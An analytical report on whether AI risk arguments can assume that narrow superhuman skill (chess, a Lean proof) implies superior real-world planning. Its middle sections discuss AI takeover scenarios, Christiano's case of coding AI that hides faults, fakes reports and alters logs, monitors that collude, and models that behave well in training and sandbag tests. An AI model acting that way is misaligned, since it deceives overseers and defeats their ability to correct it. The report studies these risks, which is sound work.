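# From Superhuman at One Task to Superior at Planning in the World: Can Safety Arguments Assume the Step?

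## What narrow skill, planning and general superiority mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have beaten the best people at particular tasks for about three decades. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Many arguments about the dangers of AI start from that record and end with a much more general system, one that makes better plans than people do, whether in business, politics or war.

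Narrow superhuman performance means doing better than the best humans at one bounded kind of task, such as chess or proving theorems. Broad planning superiority means planning better than the best humans and human organisations across most goals that matter in the real world. The safety arguments discussed here infer the second from the first, and this report calls that inference "the step".

The step matters because arguments that humans could lose control of AI usually depend on a system that can out-plan them. If people can foresee what a system will try, they can restrict it or switch it off. The worry is a system that foresees and prepares for those countermeasures, which takes combined skill with money, computers, institutions and human motives. Some routes to losing control may require less planning ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind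 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), distinguishes active loss of control from a passive kind, or gradual disempowerment. People could lose control passively by handing over one decision after another, even if no system out-planned them.

### Three superhuman performances

A pocket calculator fits the definition of narrow superhuman performance because it multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person. Calculators have been unbeatable at arithmetic for decades without gaining any other skill, and nobody fears them. Morris and colleagues, who drew up a popular grid of AI levels, do not count them as AI. The copy of their grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists calculator software under "Narrow Non-AI".

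Chess allows a much finer measurement. Under the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, each player has a number that rises after better results than expected and falls after worse ones. The difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw:

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player rated 200 points above the opponent has one of 0.76.

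ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen as the top human player in December 2026, at 2804, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. Carlsen's expected score against either of them is about 0.52 points a game, which is nearly even. Stockfish, the strongest chess program that runs on ordinary processors, had an estimated rating of about 3650 in November. The rating difference D between Stockfish and Carlsen is therefore 846, 10^(846/400) is about 130, and Carlsen's expected score is 1/131, or 0.0076. Over 200 games he would score roughly a point and a half, for example with three draws and 197 losses.

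That figure is less certain than its decimals suggest, because Elo ratings compare players within one pool and engines mostly play other engines. Pohl (2026), who tests chess engines, rates the current Stockfish at 3905. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he says no realistic human-scale numbers exist for engines this strong. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, which Banks (2026) posted for a group of volunteer testers, the top rating is 3829 in one variant of chess and 4101 in another. Using 3905 in the formula lowers Carlsen's expected score to about one point in 570 games. There is clearly a gap, but its size is uncertain.

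Most cases are less clear-cut than chess. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses the grid of Morris and colleagues to rate AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. The copy of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* places AlphaGo one level lower, next to Deep Blue, among systems that reach at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The word "superhuman" is often used for both levels, though beating almost every expert is a weaker claim than beating every expert.

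The third performance is mathematical proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had made with Anthropic's model Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every inference. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list other AI results from the same year in *From AGI to ASI*, on fluid flow, computational complexity and quantum computing.

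No rating applies here. The performance counts as superhuman because no human had solved the problem before. But Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, so the achievement belongs to an expert and a model together. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of reporting in *Quanta Magazine*. Those results are better evidence of what a model can do when a person only chooses the problem.

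### What planning consists of

Planning means choosing a series of actions by predicting their outcomes, and revising the choice as results come in. A calculator does not plan, because it only carries out the operation someone enters.

Planning requires a goal and a way to predict what actions will do. In an AI system, the internal representation that makes these predictions possible is called a world model. The planner also has to search over possible actions, and the search grows quickly. Twelve decisions with five options each allow 5^12 sequences, about 244 million, so any planner has to discard most of them unexamined. Finally, it has to revise its plan when its predictions fail.

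A chess engine has an easy version of all this. Its goal is checkmate, the rules fix exactly what each move does to the board, and it searches again from the new position after every reply. Each part is harder outside games, for example for a doctor who wants to open a clinic in a town where she has never worked.

| Part of the plan | Skill it needs | How she learns whether she got it right |
|---|---|---|
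| Deciding which services to offer | Estimating demand from patchy figures; weighing income against medical need | Patient numbers, after a year or more; the weighing has no test |
| Getting a licence | Reading regulations, dealing with officials | A yes or no, within months |
| Raising money | Budgeting, persuading a bank | The loan within weeks; the soundness of the budget over years |
| Leasing and fitting out a building | Negotiating, scheduling contractors | An opening date and a bill |
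| Hiring staff | Judging people | Slowly, and never for the candidates she turned away |
| Winning the trust of residents and local doctors | Social understanding, patience | Mixed signals over years |
| Coping with surprises | Noticing trouble early, knowing when to change course | Often never, because she cannot see how the other course would have gone |

Excelling at one part of a plan does little to make up for failing at another. For example, a clinic without a licence cannot open, even if its budget is perfect. This is the reason to doubt that a system with one superhuman skill would also be a superhuman planner.

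However, the doctor does not need every skill herself, since she can hire an accountant and a lawyer, and an AI system might likewise buy or borrow the skills it lacks. That reduces the skills a planner needs, but someone still has to notice which skill is missing, pick a person who has it, and judge whether the advice is any good. The plan also depends on what other people plan to do. The landlord wants a higher rent, and a rival practice may cut its prices once it hears of hers. It is harder to predict people who are also predicting her than to predict how long the plumbing will take.

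### Well-specified and open-ended tasks

The last column of the table suggests a distinction that recurs in most of the evidence on AI, between well-specified and open-ended tasks. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a quick, reliable way to check success. In an open-ended task, part of the work is deciding what to aim for and what counts as good.

Chess is well specified, and so is proving a theorem once someone has stated it in Lean. The checks on the Riemann proof give an idea of how far specification can go. Eight days before the proof's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask of any such proof. Does the theorem as written in Lean mean what mathematicians mean by it? Does Lean accept the code without errors? Is the result it proves really that theorem and not a different one? And does the proof depend on a flaw in Lean's own core? Torres reports that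 the Lean community certified the result the day after its release, a dependable verdict on a 17-million-line argument that nobody had read.

Torres also notes that those checks do not explain the proof. Turning it into something mathematicians can understand and build on is more open-ended, because people have to decide what a good explanation would be. Mathematics therefore includes both well-specified and open-ended tasks, and so does the clinic. Filling in the licence application is fairly well-specified, but deciding whether the town needs a general practice or a maternity service is open-ended, because the doctor must settle whose needs come first before she can measure how well she did.

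Good managers can sometimes reduce an open-ended task to little more than a set of well-specified ones, but someone still has to choose those tasks. If a person divides the problem and a system then completes every piece superbly, the system has shown skill at the pieces but not at dividing the problem.

### Superior at what, and to whom

Broad planning superiority means planning better than the best humans and human organisations for most goals that matter. Writers on AI differ on which goals to include and whom to compare AI with, but often use the same word.

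*A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and tests for it with a battery like those psychologists give to people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a framework with ten cognitive domains and describes models like ChatGPT as "jagged", because they are strong in mathematics, reading and writing but weak in speed and long-term memory storage. A jagged AI has uneven abilities and is weak at some tasks that people find no harder than the ones it does well. Test batteries of this sort measure ingredients of planning, such as memory and inductive reasoning, but they don't measure plans, and many clever people plan badly.

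A game-theoretic definition in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) is closer to describing a contest. It requires a superhuman AGI to outperform a representative human player in at least one game and never do worse than that player in any. Human experts must also never judge its strategy below average. This last condition is for games that are not zero-sum, where one side's gain need not be the other's loss. When the doctor and her landlord agree on a lease, both can benefit, and there is no score to show who negotiated better. Much real planning is like that. Broad planning superiority demands more than this definition, since a system could satisfy the definition by outperforming people at chess and only matching them everywhere else.

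The lowest bar for comparison is one ordinary person. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A higher bar is the best individual expert, which is where Morris and colleagues put their top level. An organisation is a higher bar still. Genewein and colleagues reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, and they explicitly exclude single-domain systems such as AlphaGo. For the clinic, these bars mean out-planning the doctor, the most gifted health manager in the country, and a hospital chain with its own lawyers, analysts and lobbyists. A system that easily out-plans the doctor could still fail to out-plan the hospital chain.

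People who use AI are an awkward benchmark for superintelligence because they keep improving. Genewein and colleagues give the extreme case, in which humans could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it. They avoid this problem by comparing a superintelligence with a fixed group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. A superintelligence should reliably beat this group in perhaps a tenth of the time. This definition is workable, but it doesn't suit questions of control, because the people who would have to contain a dangerous system in 2026 or later would have at least the tools of 2026, including other AI systems.

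Chess gives mixed evidence on how much such tools help. In August 2014 Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played two games against Stockfish with the help of an older engine and two more with a pawn's head start. He scored half a point out of two each time. Four games prove little, but help from a weaker engine did not keep him from losing to a stronger one. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, describes an analysis of 125 years of professional tournaments. It found that the share of moves matching Stockfish's choice rises faster for players born after about 1980, who grew up with strong engines at home. Other things changed for that generation too, and the measure rewards playing like Stockfish, but the result is consistent with people learning from systems that beat them.

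### Assumption, default and argument

Whether a safety argument may rely on the step depends partly on whether it treats the step as an assumption, a default or the conclusion of an argument. The doctor's business plan could contain all three. If she writes that the council will grant a licence and gives no reasons, she is making an assumption, and every later figure holds only if the licence comes. If she treats the old building as containing asbestos until a survey shows otherwise, she is using a default. She may well think asbestos unlikely, but a needless survey costs a little money, while wrongly treating the building as safe harms people's health. If she predicts forty patients a day and supports this with population figures and the waiting lists at the nearest practice, she is giving an argument, which her banker can check and dispute.

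The claim "AI that proves hard theorems will also out-plan governments" can serve as an assumption, a default or an argued premise. As an assumption, it sets up a thought experiment, so a lack of evidence is no objection to it. As a default, it guides a laboratory or a government in deciding what to guard against before the facts are in. Critics can sensibly challenge the default by comparing the harm from wrongly adopting it with the harm from wrongly rejecting it, and by asking what finding would end the precaution. The claim gives people a reason to believe that such AI will out-plan governments only when it is an argued premise. A writer who adopts it as a precaution and later counts it as a likely fact is making a mistake.

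A paper may call a premise an assumption and still give evidence for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* does this for each of the five premises it rests on. The first is that leading AI systems will continue to come from current methods: more computing power and data, learning and search, and better algorithms. The premise would be false if progress stopped or a new approach replaced the present one, and the paper makes six claims against these possibilities. According to the paper, if progress stopped, much of the proposed research would lose its relevance, but there would also be much less danger. If a new approach took over, many of the plans would no longer fit and the paper's approach to safety would need fundamental rethinking.

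Besides this evidence, the paper argues that nobody can design effective safeguards without some basic picture of how AI will develop. This is a reason to plan around the premise, but it cannot show that the premise is probable, because it would apply equally if the premise were only somewhat more likely than the alternatives.

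## Finding the step in a safety argument and deciding whether the argument needs it

Writers on AI risk rarely state the step outright. It is usually implied by a word such as "smarter" or "capable", whose meaning changes partway through the argument. For example, someone might argue that AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated every mathematician, that within a few years they will be far smarter than people, and that a system far smarter than people would foresee any attempt to switch it off. The first claim is about finding proofs, the third is about predicting what engineers, police officers and ministers will do, and the second contains the step between them.

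A reader can find the step in a longer text by writing down what the evidence shows a system doing, and then what a system would have to do to cause the harm. The step is where the text moves from the first description to the second. This often happens in a definition, because a writer who defines superintelligence as better than people at everything no longer has to argue that it plans well. The writer may assume the step without saying so, state it as a condition ("if such a system exists"), or give reasons for it.

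### The four premises inside the step

The step combines four claims, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the rest.

The breadth premise is the claim that skill extends to most kinds of task that real plans involve. A system lacks this breadth if it writes flawless licence applications for the doctor's clinic but misjudges every job candidate.

The length premise is the claim that skill holds up over months or years, with unclear goals and late feedback. A system might do any one of the clinic's tasks well for an afternoon and still fail over two years, for instance by sticking to a maternity service after the young families have moved away.

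The margin premise is that the system beats even humans who have their own AI tools. If the doctor's system plans better than a hospital chain from 2010 but only as well as a chain that uses similar systems, it lacks that margin.

The payoff premise is that better planning changes outcomes enough to matter in a world that is hard to predict. Suppose the clinic's income depends mostly on whether the town's largest factory closes, and nobody can tell whether it will. Then a brilliant plan may earn little more than a decent one.

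If any of these premises is false, the step fails, though the system may still be dangerous for other reasons.

### Arguments that make the step a condition

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: intelligence amplification (improving AI itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing covers planning, forecasting and setting priorities to reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents. Katja Grace points out in *Superintelligence 8*, her guide to the chapter for a 2014 reading group, that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation.

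That definition already contains most of the step. It assumes long plans, because the goals are distant, and a large margin over other planners, because the comparison is with all of civilisation, including everyone else's AI. A system with the strategizing superpower out-plans everybody by definition. Bostrom then asks what such a system could do if it existed and wanted control. Even if his answer is entirely right, it doesn't make a theorem prover any more likely to become such a system.

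Bostrom himself warns against inferring practical ability from a score. If a future AI were shown to have an IQ of 6,455, he writes, nobody would know what it could do, since it might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for answering test questions. The same caution applies to a chess rating of 3905.

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional in which "it" means superintelligence. Such a conditional can guide policy even if nobody is close to building superintelligence, because it identifies what governments would need to prevent. It doesn't include an estimate of how close existing systems are, and a government enforcing a ban would also need a way to recognise superintelligence before anyone finished building it.

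Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) attaches a date and a much more modest description. Its first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power when done at an advanced level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
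- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

Only the capability condition compares the system with humans, and "some set of tasks" doesn't have to include strategy. A system would qualify if it were superhuman at engineering, planned about as well as an ordinary manager and roughly understood why power is useful. The planning condition is deliberately loose. The Alignment Newsletter's summary explains that the system doesn't need a literal planning algorithm and that human cognition would count. So a critic can object that theorem provers cannot plan better than governments and still accept Carlsmith's first premise.

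Carlsmith's argument may still rely on the step later. His next premise, that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, is conditional on the first, and the argument ends with systems seeking power to an extent that causes an existential catastrophe. Ordinary managers who try to seize power over humanity fail, so the argument needs a reason why AI systems would succeed, whether better planning, some other advantage or people's dependence on them. *Power seeking AI and existential risk* reports Carlsmith's overall estimate as roughly 5% by 2070, which he raised a year later to more than 10%. Because his first premise is a forecast, news about AI progress can change that estimate, whereas no news could refute Bostrom's starting supposition.

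### Arguments that try to earn the step

Bostrom gives a reason to think narrow skill could become broad. A system with the intelligence amplification superpower could use it to acquire whatever it lacked. Grace's summary gives the example of an AI that is good at AI research and builds its own social skills. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, programmers first do most of the work on a "seed" AI. The AI then becomes better than they are at designing AI, improves itself rapidly, develops the remaining superpowers and only afterwards secretly plans to take control.

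This argument reasonably starts from programming and mathematics, the fields where AI's narrow skill is most evident. But a system trying to improve a skill needs some way to tell whether it has improved. Chess programs get this feedback from millions of fast games, while the doctor gets far slower and patchier feedback on her hiring decisions. A better AI researcher might find ways around this, for example by learning from records of past hiring or by needing fewer examples. That would have to be shown, and it is hardest to show for long plans. Self-improvement therefore supports the breadth premise better than the length premise. Bostrom also finds it conceivable that a system's abilities would be uneven, for instance that a large collective of human-like minds would have the economic superpower but lack the strategizing one.

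Another argument relies on the human precedent. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's companion website, points out that our ancestors never had to build anything like a skyscraper or a moon rocket. People can build them because they can learn about fields they were not born understanding. Selection on a fairly narrow range of ancient problems thus produced a very broad ability. This is real evidence that broad ability can arise this way, but it comes from a single case, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that generality comes in degrees and has no mature formal theory.

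Bostrom uses the same precedent to support the payoff premise. He argues that human brains have only a slightly expanded set of faculties compared with other animals' brains, and that this was enough to make humans dominant on Earth, so a much larger gain should bring enormous power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who replied that much larger increases in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

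Grace raised a different doubt. If people became powerful because they could pass knowledge on, the precedent is evidence more for the power of better communication and storage than for the power of a cleverer individual. One member of her reading group added that humans 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to a modern person with the internet. Another answered that prehistoric humans had already spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did. Human minds did give people some advantage before there were libraries, but most of their power came later, as knowledge accumulated. An AI system that starts with that knowledge could skip much of the wait, so the precedent leaves the payoff premise plausible but unsettled.

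The third argument extrapolates from benchmarks, standard sets of test problems for AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will soon speed up technological progress. They write as longtermists, who hold that the effects of present actions on the far future matter greatly. They predicted that within five years models would surpass the smartest human researchers "in basically every important cognitive domain". James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, challenged them on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He had already written a critique of Bostrom, and the forum's page *Superintelligence (book)* lists several parts of it.

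According to Fodor, the only support for that prediction was rising scores on three tests: GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level), RE-Bench (optimising machine-learning code) and SWE-Bench (real software tasks). MacAskill and Moorhouse also mentioned that models could answer questions with more general knowledge than any living person. Fodor complained that they never explained what a cognitive domain was or why these tests should predict performance in all the important ones. Psychologists who design a test for people have to show that its scores predict something beyond the test, and he thought AI researchers had done far less of this.

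One of the pair replied that Fodor had mostly represented them accurately, and agreed that benchmarks do not necessarily generalise to real work. He defended breadth on other grounds. If someone wrote a long list of varied cognitive tasks before learning what language models are good at, he expected the best models to do well on the large majority of them. He also conceded that models could not yet carry out long tasks reliably and lacked the unwritten knowledge that experts pick up on the job.

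Sorted by premise, the dispute looks like this:

| Premise | Support from MacAskill and Moorhouse | Objection or concession |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Rising scores in science, software and AI research; good results expected on most of a long, varied list of tasks | Fodor: nobody has shown that the tests predict performance across all important domains |
| Length | Little, beyond the general trend of improvement | The reply conceded in 2025 that models did not reliably carry out long tasks |
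| Margin | AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans | Fodor: the calculation credits AI with better computing each year but gives human researchers no credit for their own better tools |
| Payoff | In several areas of software, doubling research effort more than doubled performance | Fodor: the estimates cover four narrow areas, and two of them span only ten and four years |

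The number 500 comes from comparing growth of about 25-fold a year in AI research capacity with growth of about 4% a year in the number of human researchers. Even if both figures are right, they describe the total amount of thinking, and AIs could do an enormous amount of thinking about well-specified tasks without doing any about open-ended ones. The payoff estimates are also about research output, so applying them to plans for winning an election or a war would need a separate argument.

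Some of Fodor's evidence is now out of date. To show how weak the models were, he cited a set of new mathematics problems on which the best model scored 25% and every other model scored under 5%. Torres reports that in November 2026 the Lean community certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Fodor's logical objection still holds, because a Lean-checked proof is another success at a well-specified task. But anyone confident that models would stay weak at mathematics would have been badly wrong.

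### Serious harm without better planning

In the same reply, the defender of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* conceded that the best accounts of why AI could speed up economic growth tenfold do not depend on AI becoming superhuman in some very comprehensive way. This concession strengthens the essay because, if he is right, its main conclusion needs only a weaker claim than the sweeping sentence about every cognitive domain. Arguments about loss of control deserve the same check, since the conclusion may still hold even if a critic refutes the step.

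#### Dependence on systems that excel at short tasks

*AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argued that AI would gain much less of an advantage in long-term strategy than in tasks people can check quickly. If so, people using AI tools for short tasks could compete with an AI that makes long-term plans. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this picture, including the doubts about an AI that outwits humanity through elaborate strategy, but he still thought people could lose control to systems whose long-term planning was only human-level.

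His example is a company with an AI that writes software. The AI knows a lot about code, servers and user behaviour, but it understands the business as a whole no better than a person does, and perhaps worse. The company can train it by reading its code and judging its explanations, or by running the code and checking the results. Running the code is usually more informative, especially once the AI's work is too advanced for reviewers to follow. But training on results rewards anything that makes them look good, including code that hides its own faults, fakes user reports or alters the logs.

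Suppose the company discovers the trick some weeks later, because customers have stopped coming back, and trains the AI not to do it again. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the company would eventually notice, which requires looking further ahead than anybody intended. Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of the intended lesson. He adds that the training could also select for systems that already have long-term goals. If 5% of systems have such goals and the other 95% take every short-term chance to cheat, the company will keep catching and correcting the 95%.

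People across the economy would come to rely on some AI systems to detect and contain bad behaviour by other AI systems. If the underlying fault were widespread, the monitoring systems might join in the bad behaviour. This could happen even if no system could make a better ten-year plan than a good executive, so the argument doesn't need the length premise. The argument also weakens a common objection to the margin premise, that people will have AI tools too, because in this scenario people can't trust those tools. In 2022, Christiano put the chance of a significant problem of this kind at 40%, which he called a wild guess, and the overall chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%.

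One participant objected that the story requires businesses to ignore the danger Christiano describes. Even a superhuman system would find it hard to hide its tampering nearly every time, so some of the damage would be discovered. A company also suffers when its own AI cheats, as it does from dishonest employees or poor accounting, and companies spend heavily to prevent both. On this view, the problem is unlike climate change, where polluters impose most of the harm on others.

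Another participant thought the comparison with climate change held. Companies would apply a standard remedy that removed the visible failures, nobody would have much reason to investigate further, and the remaining risk would fall on society, as with the overuse of antibiotics. Christiano expected that companies could quickly train away any problem common enough to hurt their profits. He thought this was part of the danger, because a company can remove the failures it sees without removing their cause.

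Another proposal was to divide the work among several AIs. One would suggest a feature and name the measure it should improve, another would write the code, and a third would be rewarded for finding bugs, while people watched simple figures such as page-loading times. Christiano liked the idea and was fairly optimistic about it, but he compared it to laypeople overseeing the senior engineers who build Amazon, when each engineer cares only about looking good that day. How well the approach works depends on the gap in expertise between the AIs and their overseers.

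This route is an alternative to the step, but it works only if companies train heavily on results, such training produces concealment, and the usual corrections fail to remove it. Evidence about how AI systems cheat on short tasks bears directly on these premises, while long-range planning has little relevance to them.

A related suggestion in the thread was that a mediocre planner could accumulate money and influence, which are useful for almost any goal and look normal to seek. The system would need no detailed plan for taking over, and could act once it was strong enough. A defender of the essay replied by asking why an AI would be more likely to succeed at this than ambitious people with the same tools. Whatever restrains such people, including coordination among their rivals and the threat of retaliation, should also restrain the AI unless it is significantly more capable than its human-run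 adversaries. The accumulation argument therefore still needs something close to the margin premise, which makes it weaker than Christiano's.

#### Speed and number of copies

An organisation can run many copies of an AI system at once, and each copy may think faster than a person. Christiano offered a rough rule for what this is worth in scientific work: doubling the time that a group spends is about as useful as quadrupling the number of people in it. If output is proportional to time, it must then grow with the square root of the headcount:

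output ∝ T × √N

Here N is the number of workers and T is the working time of each. Ten thousand copies of a competent worker would produce about 100 times as much as one copy in the same period, as would a single copy running 100 times faster. By this rule, increasing speed raises output far more than increasing the number of workers by the same factor, though Christiano stressed that such quantities are hard to measure.

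Real plans involve a lot of waiting, which limits how much speed helps. The reply to Fodor gives an example in which AI does a fifth of a researcher's work 1,000 times faster and nothing can replace the other four-fifths. The total time falls to 0.8 + 0.2/1000 of what it was, so the researcher works only about 1.25 times as fast. Similarly, in the clinic example, a thousand copies of a brilliant planner would still wait months for the council's licence decision. Speed matters most where events happen inside computers and the other side must react at once.

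The amount of information an AI can take in might also give it an advantage. A participant in the discussion of Barak and Edelman supposed that the head of Amazon could read about 1,000 pages of reports in a day, while an AI could take in the company's raw data directly, which he estimated at about 30 million times as much. He argued that if a central decision-maker benefits from all that information, the AI has an advantage over a human chief executive. If it is instead enough for many short-task systems to digest the data and report upwards, he argued, those systems may settle nearly every decision before it reaches the human, and the company has built a long-term planner out of short-term parts. Barak, discussing a similar question, doubted that information processing was the main constraint on a job like the US presidency.

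If the dilemma is sound, an argument based on the speed and number of AI systems can still depend on the step. The planner would be a combination of models, data and staff, and testing one model on its own would miss it. Such an argument avoids the step only when the harm comes from volume alone, for example when the systems produce more work than people can check.

#### Superiority in a few decisive fields

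A system might also be superhuman in one or two fields so important that ordinary ability is enough elsewhere. Bostrom considers an engineering AI that lacks other advanced skills but can invent technology that gives overwhelming power to whoever controls it. He also retells one of Yudkowsky's takeover scenarios, in which the AI makes a scientific breakthrough that people could not make. Bostrom remarks that the remaining stages require only human intelligence, and the strategy is also human-level, since a human thought up the whole scenario.

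Bostrom himself states the main objection. To invent powerful technology in practice, the engineering AI might have to interpret vague requests, predict how a design will behave in the real world, cope with unexpected faults and obtain materials. If so, it would need wide abilities, and the narrow route would depend on the breadth premise after all.

The discussion of *The bullseye framework*, a post arguing against AI doom, contains a sharper version of the dispute. One side argued that to conquer the world, an agent would have to be close to the best in every relevant area, including technology research, engineering, running large organisations and communicating with people. Hardly any human is close to the best in all of these, so this side thought it very unlikely that an AI would be. The other side answered that taking control of people has a lot in common with running a multinational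 company, which people will want AI systems to do. If so, developers would deliberately aim for much of the dangerous combination of skills.

The human comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person has only one career to master everything, while many copies of a model can work in different fields and a developer can train one model on all of them. The reply also has a gap. Companies operate under laws and with the consent of banks, customers and staff, so being good at running one doesn't prove the ability to overpower people who would object.

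Grace's reading group used finance as a test case. One member feared an AI that could beat everyone else at trading. It would work inside an accepted institution such as a hedge fund, and by the time anyone objected, it or its owners might hold trillions. Another member replied that people would sooner shut the stock markets and go back to signing paper on the trading floor than tolerate such dominance. Unlike a chess player who is losing, governments can change the rules partway through by closing an exchange, freezing accounts or canceling contracts. Defenders of the scenario answered that the money might by then have bought other things, including research into more general AI. They also conceded that the AI would have to be far better than competing systems.

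The danger of superiority in one decisive field would depend on how quickly whoever had it could turn success there into power elsewhere, and on how long other people took to notice. A scientific discovery that someone can use once, in secret, is a more plausible source of that danger than a long run of publicly visible profits in the markets.

### Claims that a model plans too poorly to be dangerous

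Developers can make the opposite mistake. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some safety cases argue that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, for instance because it loses track of long plans. In one respect this is easier to argue than the step, because the step needs all four premises and a developer can refute it by showing that any one is false.

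Even if the step fails, the developer still has to show that the model's inability to plan would prevent the harm in question. A model that cannot manage a two-year plan may still write code that conceals its own faults, which is all that Christiano's argument initially requires. A safety case that addresses only a single model's long-term plans does not cover thousands of copies working together or a capable person supplying the plan.

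Being unable to plan also differs from having no long-term goals. Barak and Edelman's argument rests partly on goals. They argue that systems built for short-term tasks cannot by design want to take over the world, though they allow in a footnote that training might produce long-term goals by accident. In reply, Vanessa Kosoy described how a system with such goals, if it could tell training from real use, might behave as expected throughout training and differently afterwards. Poor results on planning tests would not answer her, since such a system might have reasons to do badly.

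Fodor's demand that tests should predict something beyond themselves applies to failures as much as to successes. A model may fail a planning test because it cannot plan, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or none of the software that real users would give it. Repetition matters too. Take a hypothetical model that succeeds at a harmful task in 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

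1 − 0.9^n

which passes 90% at the 22nd attempt. Where the first failure would raise the alarm, a 10% success rate may be tolerable. Where failures go unnoticed and cost nothing, it gives hardly any protection. A developer who quotes the success rate should therefore also say how many attempts are possible and who would notice them.

Any such claim also goes out of date quickly. The mathematics scores that Fodor cited in 2025 were accurate, but anyone who had built a safety case on them would have had to withdraw it by the end of 2026. A developer who relies on a model being poor at planning has to repeat the tests for each new model and whenever users give an old model better tools. The developer should also state in advance which result would end that reliance.

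## Testing what carries over from games to the world

Game-playing programs are a good first test of the breadth premise because they clearly plan, and the best do it far better than any person. If that skill doesn't carry over to opening a clinic, we should be able to say which part of the method fails there.

### How Deep Blue and AlphaZero choose a move

Deep Blue relied heavily on speed. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, reports that it examined 200 million positions a second in the 1997 match, while Kasparov examined about two. The program worked through the legal moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies and so on. Few of these lines reached the end of the game, so it stopped at some depth and scored the positions there. Programs of this type score a position with a weighted sum of features such as each side's pieces, pawn structure and king safety.

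The program then works back from the scores to choose a move. Suppose one move allows replies worth +1 and 0. A good opponent will choose the reply worth 0, so the move is worth 0. If another move allows a reply worth −5, the program can reject it without checking the remaining replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a lot of computation without changing the answer. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, also credit its success to a custom chess chip, massive parallel processing, deeper search of selected lines and a database of grandmaster games. Most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people.

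AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, which indicates how promising the move is, and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network started with random settings, and the program searched by running 800 simulations before each move. After each game, training brought the network's predictions closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the moves that the search had favoured. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

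The search method is called Monte Carlo tree search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each simulation into four phases:

1. Selection follows promising moves down through the part of the tree that the search has already explored.
2. Expansion adds a new position at the end of that path.
3. Evaluation uses the network to estimate the value of the new position.
4. Backup carries the estimate back along the path and updates the average value of every move on it.

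In a common form of the selection rule, the search follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the move's average value so far, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from a position. It has tried a capture 80 times, with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.6, and a retreat 4 times, with Q = 0.40 and P = 0.1. The other 16 visits went to weaker moves. The capture scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.574 and the retreat scores 0.40 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.600, so the search tries the retreat next, despite its lower average. If that visit leaves its average unchanged, the retreat's score drops to 0.567 and the search goes back to the capture. In match play, the program plays the move with the most visits once the search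 ends.

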